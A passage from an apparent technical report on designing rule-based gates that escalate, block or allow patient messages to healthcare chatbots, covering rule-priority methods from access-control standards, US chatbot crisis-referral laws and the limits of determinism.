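The six safety failures must be among those in this table, but none of the listed causes is a missed emergency or an answered medical question. The last row also contains six failures, but the paper doesn't connect them with the safety scenarios. It says the emergencies were correctly escalated and the requests for advice and diagnosis were correctly declined, and it mentions no exceptions. If that is literally true, all six safety failures concerned the limits of scope and may have been harmless. Otherwise, some of them may have been missed emergencies.

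The table does not list wrongly stopped ordinary requests among its named causes, even though 530 of the scenarios tested ordinary scheduling and information tasks. This is mildly encouraging, but those scenarios were synthetic, and real patients are more likely to mention symptoms while booking an appointment.

### Designs that leave the model running

A rule can also alert a clinician without stopping the model. MedChat is a prototype that interviews patients about their medical history before they see a doctor. The patient sits in a private room at the clinic and talks to an animated physician on a screen, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 asks the questions. Code checks the patient's words against lists of symptoms and phrases that may indicate a threat to life, including self-harm, and alerts the supervising clinician if it finds a match (Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues, 2026, *MedChat*).

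They don't mention this safeguard interrupting the interview, so the model presumably keeps asking questions until the clinician steps in. This is an alert, not an escalation in the sense used here. It creates a duty for the clinician, but the next reply the patient gets still comes from the model, which might ask someone who has just mentioned self-harm about allergies.

The design makes some sense inside a clinic, where help is nearby and a frozen screen could upset the patient. It would make little sense for an assistant that people use at home, where an alert might go unread until morning. An operator could also both alert a clinician and send the patient a fixed reply. MedChat uses a learned classifier called Prompt Guard to filter out attempts to manipulate its model, but going by the published description, messages from patients in danger still reach the model.

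*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that leads the diagnostic process and asks physicians to carry out examinations and tests. A separate risk model flags dangers to the patient throughout the process, so that a physician, who is already involved in each case, can take over at any time. Unlike a rule-based gate, the risk model is learned, and it runs alongside the main model instead of deciding beforehand whether to call it.

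*A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) presents a "gateway" that helps people in South Carolina find maternal and child health resources. It searches 269 curated records and uses GPT-4o to write the answers. It handles emergencies with instructions for generating the response and a predefined response policy. The name "gateway" can therefore be misleading, because the model takes part in handling the emergency, which a gate would prevent.

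The user may not notice any difference. Torkian and Zhou checked five functions, including whether an emergency request produced the predefined message, and marked all five "Met". With a gate, the code would send that message whenever a rule matched. In their system, the message depends partly on GPT-4o following its instructions, and testing a single type of scenario doesn't establish how reliably it does so when people describe emergencies in other ways. Torkian and Zhou acknowledge that their checks don't assess clinical safety. But they list separating safety enforcement from response generation as a main design decision, and their emergency handling doesn't yet do this.

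### When no rule matches

Most messages to a booking assistant neither describe an emergency nor ask for medical advice, so they get the default verdict. CareConnect's default is allow. Any message that matches none of its patterns goes to GPT-4o, including one that describes an emergency in words the developers didn't foresee.

An operator can reverse this by calling the model only when a rule recognises an approved topic, such as booking or parking, and blocking everything else. That prevents the model from improvising medical advice in reply to an unrecognised emergency, but "Sorry, I can only help with appointments" is a poor answer for someone whose face has suddenly gone numb. The fixed reply should therefore also explain what to do in an emergency. Patients who phrase a routine question unusually will still get refusals. Escalating by default would avoid both problems, but staff would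 receive every message the rules don't recognise.

All these defaults treat the model as the normal way to answer a permitted question. Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar (2026), in *KumbhDoot*, start from the opposite assumption. KumbhDoot is a public-service assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela in Nashik, India, a religious gathering that brings enormous crowds to one area. Pilgrims repeatedly ask the same things in several languages, often over overloaded phone networks, and a few report a lost child or a medical problem. The assistant calls a language model only when a prepared answer will not do. Simplified, it tries the following steps in order:

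```
close match to a question already answered  ->  approved answer
match with an emergency phrase              ->  emergency reply
simple question, good match in the records  ->  answer assembled by code
anything else                               ->  call the model
```

A small encoder turns each message into a list of numbers, and the code finds close matches by measuring how similar that list is to those of stored questions. The code also compares the message with about 520 labelled examples in English, Hindi and Marathi to determine its topic. If the code calls the model, it restricts the answer to the retrieved records, then removes any citation that doesn't match one of them.

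Sakalkar and colleagues use "escalation" for their last step, moving up to the language model, whereas in this report an escalated message never reaches the model. Their first and third steps don't fit allow, block or escalate. The model isn't called, as in a block, but the user still gets the information they wanted. A clinic could use prepared answers like these for opening hours or directions, which would add a fourth outcome.

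The main benefit is cost. The researchers give the expected cost of a query as

```
E[C] = c_emb + p_A c_A + p_B c_B + p_C c_C
```

where c_emb is the cost of running the encoder. The p terms are the shares of queries that the assistant answers from a single stored answer or record (A), from several records combined by code (B) or with a language model (C), and the c terms are the corresponding costs. Since c_C is much larger than the other costs, the saving depends mainly on how small p_C is. Sakalkar and colleagues expect it to be small and to fall as the store of answered questions grows, but they haven't measured it, and they report no controlled evaluation of the system.

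For a healthcare operator, the more important issue is which questions still reach the model. In one of the researchers' examples, a 72-year-old with diabetes is arriving on Friday and wants help planning everything. No prepared answer covers that request, so it goes to the model. Someone asking where to find a particular bathing place gets a stored answer. The design reduces the number of generated answers, but the requests that still reach the model are likely to include the most personal and medically complicated ones. The design would still need rules to block or escalate some of those requests.

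KumbhDoot also creates a risk by looking for a stored answer to a similar question before it checks for emergency phrases. A pilgrim who writes "Where is the nearest hospital, my father has collapsed" might receive the stored answer to "Where is the nearest hospital?" if the two are similar enough. The address would help, but the pilgrim might never see the emergency reply. Checking for emergency phrases first would solve this.

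The researchers consider the emergency path the design's most serious limitation. They don't think keyword matching can be the main safeguard, and they recommend a permanent emergency button, emergency numbers stored on the phone, a route to a human operator and a safe default whenever the system is unsure.

### Messages whose verdict depends on the law

The law limits the operator's choice for some messages. Several US states now require certain chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. These laws mostly apply to "companion" chatbots, so a healthcare operator first has to work out whether its assistant counts as one.

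California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It requires a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

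The law has no general exemption for healthcare, but it exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service or operational purposes, which should cover a simple booking assistant. An assistant that chats with lonely patients between visits, remembers them and offers encouragement could well fall within the definition. Tessa, with its fixed course on body image, would have been harder to classify.

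The required notification resembles a crisis-line escalation, but the statute doesn't require the operator to stop calling the model. An assistant could show the crisis number and then let the model continue, provided that the protocol prevents harmful content. A gate that escalates is therefore one way to comply with the referral duty. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and escalations make these easier to count. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and a hastily written word list may not qualify.

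California has since changed these rules for children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces SB 243's specific duties towards minors and keeps the exemption for customer service. Operators that admit children must have a crisis protocol with referrals and take certain actions when a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

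Operators must also notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A fixed reply on the child's screen doesn't notify a parent, so to escalate these cases the operator needs a parent's contact details and a procedure for deciding when to use them.

New York's duty is similar, but its definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service such as 988. The rule has been in force since 5 November 2025, and violations can bring penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

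Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an "AI companion" must be designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's definition is slightly broader because it requires neither memory of the user's history nor unprompted questions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

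A booking assistant ordinarily meets none of New York's conditions, and the law also exempts systems that a business uses solely for customer service. A recovery assistant that opens each week with "How have you been feeling since we last spoke?" comes much closer to meeting them. The outcome would probably depend on whether its operator designed it to simulate a relationship or just to collect symptoms.

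More states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of the year, although it names only eleven, and finds that all of them require crisis referrals. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to threats against other people or imminent violence. Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders, so a service like Tessa covered by either law would need to recognise more than explicit talk of suicide.

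Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may come closest to requiring an escalation in the strict sense. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists detection of suicidal ideation and "crisis referral interruptions" among its requirements. The word "interruptions" suggests that the ordinary conversation stops, at least briefly. Washington's law takes effect on the same day, and its definition resembles California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* criticises both laws for failing to distinguish clearly between companions and customer-service bots. A healthcare assistant that books appointments and also asks patients how they are coping may therefore be hard to classify.

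Illinois regulates the service rather than the type of chatbot, and its law favors blocking requests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or engage in therapeutic communication with clients, which includes offering emotional support in response to distress. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

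The Act covers mental and behavioural health, so it doesn't affect an assistant that declines to discuss knee pain. But at a therapy practice in Illinois, the gate should not send a message such as "Can you help me stop feeling worthless?" to a model for a comforting answer. It could block the message and refer the client to their therapist, but handing the conversation to a clinician would be kinder, and safer if the client might be at risk.

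The Act permits AI to help with administrative tasks such as scheduling and reminders, but it defines those tasks as ones that "do not involve communication". A chatbot that discusses appointment times with a client is plainly communicating, so even appointment booking isn't clearly permitted. The legislature may have meant therapeutic communication, but the definition doesn't specify that. The Act also exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that don't claim to offer therapy.

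The Illinois Act also bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states", which may be a problem for gates. New York, by contrast, requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal ideation. A rule that looks for the words "kill myself" may not legally count as AI, and it detects a phrase more than a state of mind. A learned classifier that estimates a client's suicide risk seems much closer to what the Act prohibits. An Illinois practice might therefore have a legal reason to prefer written rules, but the Act does not settle the question.

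Two other 2026 laws concern mental health. Since July, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick, so a fixed reply there should not use an invented therapist's name. Maine enacted a law on AI in therapy and psychotherapy (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026).

Neither the companion laws nor the Illinois Act requires an ordinary booking assistant to escalate a reported heart attack or refuse a question about antibiotics. Operators set these rules for clinical reasons, or because other law on medical practice, medical devices or negligence makes the alternatives risky.

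### Three difficult messages

A nurse might ask, "What's the usual adult dose of this antibiotic?" as a normal part of her work, but a patient could type the same words. Anyone can also add "I'm a nurse", so the gate would need a fact from the session, such as a staff login. CareConnect recognises only patients and administrators and declines questions about doses, so it would refuse a nurse too. That is reasonable for a patient-facing assistant, because nurses have better places to look up a dose. An assistant built for hospital staff could allow the question for verified clinicians, ideally answering from an approved drug reference.

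In the second message, a parent asks, "What's the maximum dose of paracetamol for a four-year-old?" CareConnect's scheme treats this as a request for dosage information and blocks it. Most parents who ask this probably have a feverish child and the medicine at hand, so a reply that sends them to the label or a pharmacist is adequate. But some may ask because the child has already swallowed too much, and a refusal would waste time in an emergency.

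The operator can address this in the fixed reply. After declining to give a dose, the reply can add that anyone who may have taken too much should contact a poison centre or emergency services immediately, even if they feel well. Alternatively, the code can ask "Has the child already taken any?" with buttons for yes, no and not sure. If the parent taps "no", the code blocks the request. If they tap "yes" or "not sure", it directs them to a poison centre or a clinician. This adds one tap for a worried parent but removes the guesswork. The question and answers are fixed text, so this exchange doesn't require a model.

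The third message is from a student who writes, "I'm doing an essay on teenage suicide, what are the main warning signs?" A simple keyword rule for "suicide" would escalate it. The laws don't clearly require that. New York's duty applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, and this question expresses neither. California's wording is looser because it also covers a user who "expresses" suicide, but it most naturally refers to people at risk.

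The student may still be one of those people and may find it easier to ask about an essay. A booking assistant can block the question as outside its scope and add a crisis number, and the student loses nothing. An assistant for mental health education has more reason to allow the question, since its purpose includes explaining warning signs. It could show the crisis number above the model's answer. This is still an allow because the model receives the message, and the operator has to rely on the model to handle whatever the student writes next.

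If the keyword that displays a crisis number also triggered a notice to parents, a homework question could alarm them, and a student who needed help might stop asking. The operator could show the number after a single match but notify parents only after an explicit threat, preferably once a trained person has read the conversation.

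## Which rule wins when several match

Two rules overlap when at least one message matches both. Patients often write such messages by describing a symptom and asking for something in the same sentence. If the overlapping rules have different verdicts, the gate needs a procedure for picking one, called priority resolution.

### Five rules and four messages

Suppose that a clinic's gate has these five rules:

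```
1  chest pain         ->  escalate (emergency directive)
2  self-harm          ->  escalate (crisis line)
3  dose question      ->  block
4  diagnosis request  ->  block
5  booking            ->  allow
```

The table lists four messages the clinic might receive. Assuming the patterns recognise all of their wording, the only remaining problem is choosing between the matches.

| Message | Matching rules |
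|---|---|
| My chest hurts, can I take more of my heart pills? | Chest pain, dose question |
| I keep thinking about hurting myself, can I see someone on Friday? | Self-harm, booking |
| Can I come in on Tuesday, and do you think this rash is shingles? | Diagnosis request, booking |
| Is there parking at the clinic? | None |

The first patient may be having a heart attack and needs the emergency directive. The second needs the crisis line. The third wants an appointment, which the assistant can arrange, and a diagnosis, which it should decline to give.

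### How other rule systems choose

Access-control software, which decides who may open a file or change a record, also needs a way to choose between matching rules. In XACML, an access-control language published by the standards body OASIS, each rule returns Permit or Deny, and the language defines several procedures for combining the results. "First-applicable" tests the rules in order and returns the result of the first match. "Deny-overrides" returns Deny if any rule does, and can return Permit only if none does. "Permit-overrides" is the reverse. "Only-one-applicable", which combines whole policies instead of single rules, returns an error if more than one applies. When nothing matches, all four return "NotApplicable", and the program that made the request must handle the case.

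Two other XACML procedures always return either Permit or Deny. "Permit-unless-deny" returns Deny if any rule does and Permit otherwise. "Deny-unless-permit" returns Permit if any rule does, however many others return Deny, although its name sounds more cautious. With that procedure, the clinic's booking rule would send the self-harm message to the model.

Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), denies a request if any "forbid" policy matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if any "permit" policy matches and denies it if none does. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, Cedar's developers proved with automated reasoning that the order of the policies cannot change the result.

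Each decision table, by contrast, has a "hit policy" that determines what happens when several rows match. Each row pairs conditions with an output. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), or DMN, is a standard for writing these tables, and Business Process Incubator's *DMN* explains the main hit policies. Unique treats any overlap as an error, and Any accepts an overlap only if the outputs agree. First takes the first matching row. Priority takes the matching row whose output ranks highest in a list that the table's author writes in the column heading.

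DMN users disagree about the First hit policy. In a development ticket for its own rule engine, Red Hat notes that First is still common because it forces a decision, but says that such tables are "not considered good practice" because a reader cannot tell what a row does without checking the rows above it. Business Process Incubator says that Priority can do anything First can. However, Camunda's *DMN Hit Policy* does not list Priority among the supported hit policies, so a developer using that engine would need a workaround. One option is Collect, which gathers all the matching outputs and can return the largest if they are numbers.

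Some systems rank individual rules instead of outputs. Red Hat's own decision tables have a Resolved Hit setting that lets an author give row 10 priority over row 5 without moving either. Cerbos, another access-control product, looks for the policy with the most specific scope.

The next table applies all these methods to the clinic's messages. A few of the methods need further assumptions. If no matching rule has the overriding verdict, escalate wins over the remaining verdicts. The priority numbers are 100 for self-harm, 90 for dose questions (raised after a complaint), 80 for chest pain, 40 for diagnosis requests and 10 for booking. One rule is more specific than another if every message that matches the first also matches the second, but not the other way round.

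| Method | Heart pills | Self-harm and Friday | Rash and Tuesday | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match, rules 1 to 5 | Emergency | Crisis line | Block | Default |
| First match, rules 5 to 1 | Block | Allow | Allow | Default |
| Block overrides everything | Block | Crisis line | Block | Default |
| Allow overrides everything | Emergency | Allow | Allow | Default |
| Numbered priority | Block | Crisis line | Block | Default |
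| Most specific rule | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Default |
| No overlap permitted | Error | Error | Error | Default |
| Highest severity | Emergency | Crisis line | Block | Default |

Testing the rules from 1 to 5 gives the same verdicts as the highest-severity method, but only because this list happens to be ordered from most to least severe. If the order were reversed, the gate would send a message about self-harm to the model.

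The priority numbers would also work if the chest pain rule had the highest one. They fail here because whoever raised the dose rule's priority was presumably thinking about dose questions and did not check which other rules it would now outrank. This mistake is easier to make when a gate has more rules.

Choosing the more specific rule works well when one rule covers a single document and another covers the whole folder, but the clinic's rules are not nested like that. The chest-pain and dose rules each match some messages that the other does not, so neither is more specific. A programmer could instead count the words each pattern requires, but then a dose pattern that needs three words would beat a chest-pain pattern that needs two, although the number of words has nothing to do with the danger.

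The default verdict decides the parking question under every method. A gate that followed Cedar would refuse to answer it, while CareConnect's default would pass it to the model.

### Why escalation must rank above blocking

When access control rules disagree, letting the denial win is the safe choice. Someone wrongly refused a photo loses a little time, but nobody can undo the mistake of showing a private one. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the same principle to the actions of AI agents.

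In the clinic, the same principle produces a reply such as "I can't advise on medicines. Please ask your pharmacist." The gate has kept the message from the model, which is all access control requires, but the reply sends someone with a possible heart attack to a pharmacy. Block and escalate both prevent the model call, so ranking block higher adds no protection against the model and only replaces an urgent reply with a less useful one. Escalate therefore has to rank above block.

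Treating both verdicts as Deny and attaching the fixed reply to the rule does not reliably determine which reply the patient receives. In XACML, the reply could be attached as an obligation, an instruction that accompanies a decision. But deny-overrides can stop at the first Deny it finds, and it may test the rules in any order, so OASIS warns that the set of obligations is not deterministic. The heart-pills message would always get a Deny, but the patient might receive the emergency number one time and the advice about pharmacists another.

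In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for company AI agents that has three verdicts. Allow lets an action proceed, Deny stops it, and Approve pauses it until a person agrees. They rank Deny highest, then Approve, then Allow. This makes sense in a company, where a manager should not be able to approve something the rules prohibit. If a clinic copied the ranking and replaced Approve with escalate, its gate would block the heart-pills message.

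The proposal, which comes from a company that sells such software, is also inconsistent about priority numbers. In one passage, rules are compared by number first and the ranking of verdicts only breaks ties, so an Allow with a high number could beat a Deny. In another, Deny wins whenever an Allow rule and a Deny rule both match. An operator would have to decide which reading to follow before using numbers in a gate, because under the first, one badly chosen number could let an emergency reach the model.

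Putting escalate at the top also has a drawback, because one mistaken emergency match then overrides every other rule, including those that matched the message correctly.

### Severity as a maximum

Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal definition of XACML, point out that standards written in English paragraphs lead to misinterpretation. The highest-severity method is short enough to state exactly. First, rank the verdicts:

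```
allow < block < escalate
```

For a message m, let R(m) be the set of rules that match it, v(r) the verdict of rule r, and d the default verdict. The gate's verdict V(m) is then

```
V(m) = max { v(r) : r in R(m) }    if at least one rule matches
V(m) = d                           if no rule matches
```

For the heart-pills message, R(m) contains the chest-pain rule and the dose rule. Their verdicts are escalate and block, and the maximum is escalate.

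The order of the rules does not affect the verdict, because R(m) is a set and its maximum depends only on its members.

Adding a blocking or escalating rule also never lowers a verdict, as long as the default is allow or block. If the new rule doesn't match a message, nothing changes. If it matches along with older rules, the result is the higher of the old verdict and the new rule's verdict, so it can't fall. If the new rule is the only match, its verdict replaces the default, which is no higher than block. If the default is escalate, a new blocking rule could lower a verdict, because messages that used to go to staff would now get a refusal.

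This makes the gate easier to maintain. A clinician who thinks of another way to describe a stroke can add it as an emergency rule without studying the existing rules, because the new rule cannot cancel any of their escalations. Cedar's documentation gives a similar reason for letting "forbid" win, which is that readers can then understand each "forbid" policy without considering any present or future "permit" policy.

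The three-step ranking doesn't settle which reply to send when two escalations match. "My chest hurts and I don't want to live any more" matches both the chest-pain and self-harm rules, and both return escalate. The operator can extend the ranking:

```
allow < block < clinician handoff < crisis line < emergency directive
```

Ranking the emergency directive above the crisis line also suits someone who has just taken an overdose. But a patient who matches both rules may need both numbers, so a fixed reply that gives both would be better than either reply alone. If the programmer leaves the tie unresolved and the code uses the first match, the order of the rules again determines the reply.

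The two properties also assume that every rule runs without an error. Cedar skips a policy that fails, which has the same effect as deleting it. In the clinic, skipping a faulty chest-pain rule would lower the verdict on the heart-pills message from escalate to block. Cedar's designers considered denying any request that triggered an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty policy to 100 working ones might then shut down the application. XACML's deny-overrides returns an error instead of Permit if a rule that might have denied the request fails.

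An operator could also let a model choose between the matching rules. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CUGA, an agent that carries out tasks such as finding doctors who accept a patient's insurance. Its rules that block a request take precedence over those that guide the agent, much as they would in a ranking by severity. CUGA can also match rules by meaning, and if several match closely enough, a language model selects the most appropriate one and gives a reason. This may help when matches are approximate. But a clinic that used it to choose between escalate and block would again depend on a model's reading of the message, which the gate was supposed to avoid.

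No method can account for text that hasn't arrived yet. A user comment on OMG's *DMN 1.4 RTF*, which collects proposed changes to the standard, points out that in an interactive system a low-priority rule may already have a result while a high-priority rule still lacks information, so both First and Priority become unpredictable. A patient might send "Can I take more of my heart pills?" and only then add "My chest hurts". The gate would block the first message and escalate the second. The second message may never come, which is another reason for the fixed reply to dose questions to mention emergencies.

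### New allow rules and exceptions for staff

If the clinic blocks messages by default, the parking question gets a refusal until someone adds a rule that allows it. This rule lowers the verdict from block to allow, as intended, but allow rules can also admit messages that their writers did not anticipate.

Suppose the clinic never wrote a rule to block dose questions because the default already blocked them. Someone then adds a rule that allows messages about repeat prescriptions. "Can I take two of my repeat prescription tablets tonight?" matches the new rule, so it goes to the model. A rule blocking dose questions would also have matched, and the block would have taken priority.

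Cedar's guide *Basic policy construction in Cedar* calls these two kinds of refusal implicit and explicit denies. An implicit deny lasts only until someone adds a matching permit, whereas an explicit deny overrides any permit. An operator whose gate blocks by default should therefore still write explicit deny rules for anything that must never reach the model.

Language models often miss this distinction when they write rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a model turn 372 written access requirements into code. With a single prompt, it implemented only 37.5% of the prohibitions correctly. A typical mistake was to set the default to deny without writing a rule for the prohibited action. Breaking each requirement into parts and testing the code raised the figure to 87.5%. They write that a default without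 a deny rule "enforces nothing", which is slightly too strong, since the default still refuses the action unless another rule allows it.

Exceptions for staff cause the opposite problem. A hospital may want to let nurses ask about standard doses, but adding a rule that allows dose questions from nurses has no effect, because the dose rule still matches and block outranks allow. The exception has to go inside the blocking rule:

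```
block dose questions
    unless the session belongs to a verified clinician
```

NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* includes a similar rule, which forbids every action unless the user has a "break-glass" (emergency access) attribute. Editing a rule like this can lower verdicts. The guarantee covers only adding rules, so someone should check every new exception as carefully as a new allow rule.

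The clinic also has to define the exception narrowly. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that models sometimes turn a permission for "the assigned nurse" into one for every nurse. Several rules may also need the exception. If a ward nurse writes "Patient has chest pain, what's the usual aspirin dose?", the message would still match the chest-pain rule, and the assistant would tell the nurse to call an ambulance. If there are more than a few such cases, it is simpler to write a separate set of rules for staff and select the set based on the user's login. The maximum then works as before within each set.

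### Rules that hide, repeat or contradict each other

As a gate gains rules, some of them stop having any effect. Network firewalls have the same problem, because a firewall typically checks traffic against a long ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. The terms firewall administrators use for faulty rules are also useful for gates.

A rule is shadowed if an earlier rule with a different verdict catches every message that would match it. Suppose a first-match gate blocks any message that contains "pills", and a later rule escalates "took too many pills". Every message that matches the second rule also matches the first, so the gate never escalates an overdose described in those words. The second rule looks correct in the file, and a test of that rule alone would pass.

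The highest-severity method solves this problem because escalate now wins. But it can also let a stricter rule keep a more permissive one from taking effect. If a clinic adds a rule that allows "leaflet about chest pain", the chest-pain rule still matches and escalates the message, so the new rule never changes a verdict.

A redundant rule can be removed without changing any verdict. A rule that escalates "crushing chest pain" is redundant if another rule already escalates "chest pain" and sends the same reply. The clinic's booking rule is also redundant if the default is allow. Allow is the lowest verdict, so under the highest-severity method an allow rule cannot override any other rule, and messages that match no other rule pass by default. The booking rule matters only if the clinic changes the default to block.

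Rules contradict each other if they overlap and have different verdicts. Some contradictions are deliberate, such as the one between the rules for chest pain and dose questions, and the ranking settles them. Others arise because people disagree. If reception staff allow questions about repeat prescriptions and the pharmacy team blocks them, the gate will apply the pharmacy team's rule, and reception staff may never learn why theirs doesn't work.

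Software can find many of these faults. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that translates access policies into mathematical formulas and uses a solver to check every possible request. It reports permits that have no effect because another permit already covers them, permits that a "forbid" policy always overrides, and conditions that can never be true. AWS calls the first kind "shadowed", although in firewall terms they are closer to redundant. The "BMI" pattern from the eating-disorder filter would be an example of the third kind in a gate that converts messages to lower case.

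The tool can also compare two versions of a policy set. In AWS's example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing site into three. The original let owners see all their photos and everyone see public image files. The new version has a separate "forbid" policy for private photos. The comparison shows that this version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the restriction into an "unless" clause makes the two versions equivalent. A clinic could make the same mistake with its exception for nurses.

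Such proofs work because access requests have a fixed set of fields. A similar check could cover rules about age or login status, but free text is harder. Nearly any pair of word patterns overlaps, because a patient can write one message with a sentence that matches each. A tool that listed every possible overlap would flag almost every pair of rules. For the same reason, a clinic cannot follow DMN's Unique policy, which requires rules that never overlap.

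Looking for overlaps in real messages is more useful. The gate can test every rule on every message, even after it has found an emergency, and record each match along with the rule that decided the verdict. This should add little time. AWS reports that Cedar typically returns a decision in less than a millisecond with hundreds of policies, though matching text patterns may take longer. Staff can then review pairs of rules that often match together but give different verdicts. Before changing a rule, they can run the old and new versions on stored messages and read every message whose verdict changes. Unlike a solver, this method finds only faults that show up in messages already sent.

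### The order of questions in triage

Nurses have long ranked problems by severity. Many emergency departments use the Manchester Triage System to decide how soon each patient needs to be seen. The nurse selects a chart for the main complaint and works down its list of signs, starting with those that threaten life. The first sign that applies determines which of five urgency levels the patient gets. Nurses who triage by telephone also usually ask about life-threatening symptoms first.

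This is the clinic's first-match method applied to a list sorted by severity. As long as the list stays sorted, it gives the same verdict as taking the maximum, because no more severe rule can come after the first match. KumbhDoot, the pilgrims' assistant, has one step out of order because it checks for stored answers before emergency phrases. A gate that calculates the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its rules.

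The comparison with triage is imperfect because triage levels all measure urgency, whereas block mostly marks the limits of what the assistant may discuss. A dose question, for example, is not necessarily more urgent than a booking request. Block ranks above allow because the model must not answer a blocked request, and below escalate because a person in danger needs help first.

Nurses also ask about signs that the patient hasn't mentioned. If a caller asked whether he could take more heart pills, a nurse would probably ask why, and he might then mention his chest pain. A gate that reads only the first message treats everything the patient left out as absent. A fixed question, like the one suggested for the paracetamol message, can partly make up for this: "Do you have chest pain or trouble breathing right now?"

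### Messages with an answerable half

The patient with the rash asked for a Tuesday appointment and a diagnosis. Under the highest-severity method, the gate blocks the whole message, so the patient doesn't get the appointment, although booking appointments is the assistant's main job. If the allow rule took priority instead, the gate would send the diagnosis request to the model.

The simplest solution is a better fixed reply that explains that the assistant doesn't diagnose rashes and offers a button for booking an appointment. The button can open an ordinary form with free slots, so the model never sees the question about shingles. The patient has the small inconvenience of choosing Tuesday again.

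A more elaborate gate could split the message and test each part separately. "Can I come in on Tuesday?" would go to the model, and "Do you think this rash is shingles?" would get the fixed reply. Raghav and colleagues propose a similar step, in which the system allows a request but removes personal data before the model receives it.

Splitting medical messages is riskier because the parts may depend on each other. If a patient writes "These tablets are for my heart. Can I take two more?", a dose pattern that needs both "tablets" and "take" would match the whole message but neither sentence alone. The gate should therefore test the whole message first and consider splitting it only if the verdict is block. It would also have to leave the blocked part out of the conversation history, or the model would receive it on the next turn. Even then, the remaining part might refer to the blocked one,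 as in "and can I come in on Tuesday if it is?"

If the overall verdict is escalate, the gate should not split the message. The patient who mentioned self-harm also asked to see someone on Friday. If the model booked that appointment, a cheerful confirmation might suggest that the problem can wait until then. The crisis reply can instead say that the clinic will also help with an appointment, ideally through a member of staff.

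The emergency reply to the heart-pills message can tell the patient to call emergency services immediately and then, without answering the second question, suggest asking the call handler about the pills. The clinic could write a reply like this for every pair of rules, but five rules form 10 pairs and 40 rules form 780. It could use records of which rules match together to decide which replies are worth writing.

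## What determinism guarantees

A gate with fixed rules gives the same verdict whenever the same message arrives in the same session state. The main argument for gates starts from this property:

1. Some decisions, such as whether to send a patient to emergency services, must never be wrong.
2. Nobody can promise that of a language model, because its output is a matter of probability.
3. A rule can make the right decision every time.
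4. So a rule should make these decisions.

Some published designs more or less assume the third premise. Hasan and colleagues credit CareConnect's patterns with "deterministic safety guarantees". *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up assistant with an emergency module "designed to strictly intercept life-threatening queries".

The first premise sets a standard that no triage nurse meets, but it identifies the errors that a design should work hardest to prevent. Good evidence supports the second. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a simulated airline customer service agent on 50 tasks, with five attempts at each. The model's temperature was set to 0, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time. The model succeeded in 29.6% of the attempts, but it completed only 8% of the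 tasks on all five. Some of the variation may have come from GPT-4.1, which played the customers.

Making the model deterministic would not stop its decisions from depending on how a case is worded. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, ran a version of Llama 3.1 deterministically on synthetic banking cases. When they reversed the order of the facts and softened the wording but kept every number the same, the model changed its decision in a third of the cases. A rule-based gate can be just as sensitive to wording.

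### The same text or the same meaning

A rule always gives the same verdict on the same text. The third premise is the much stronger claim that a rule gives the right verdict however the same meaning is worded.

Suppose patients describe a heart attack in many different wordings. Wording p makes up a share w_p of these messages, and a check misses it with probability m_p. The overall miss rate is then

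```
M = sum over all wordings p of  w_p × m_p
```

When the session state is the same, each m_p is exactly 0 or 1 for a rule, while for a model it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Determinism therefore does not limit the size of M, which for a gate is the share of messages whose wording no pattern covers.

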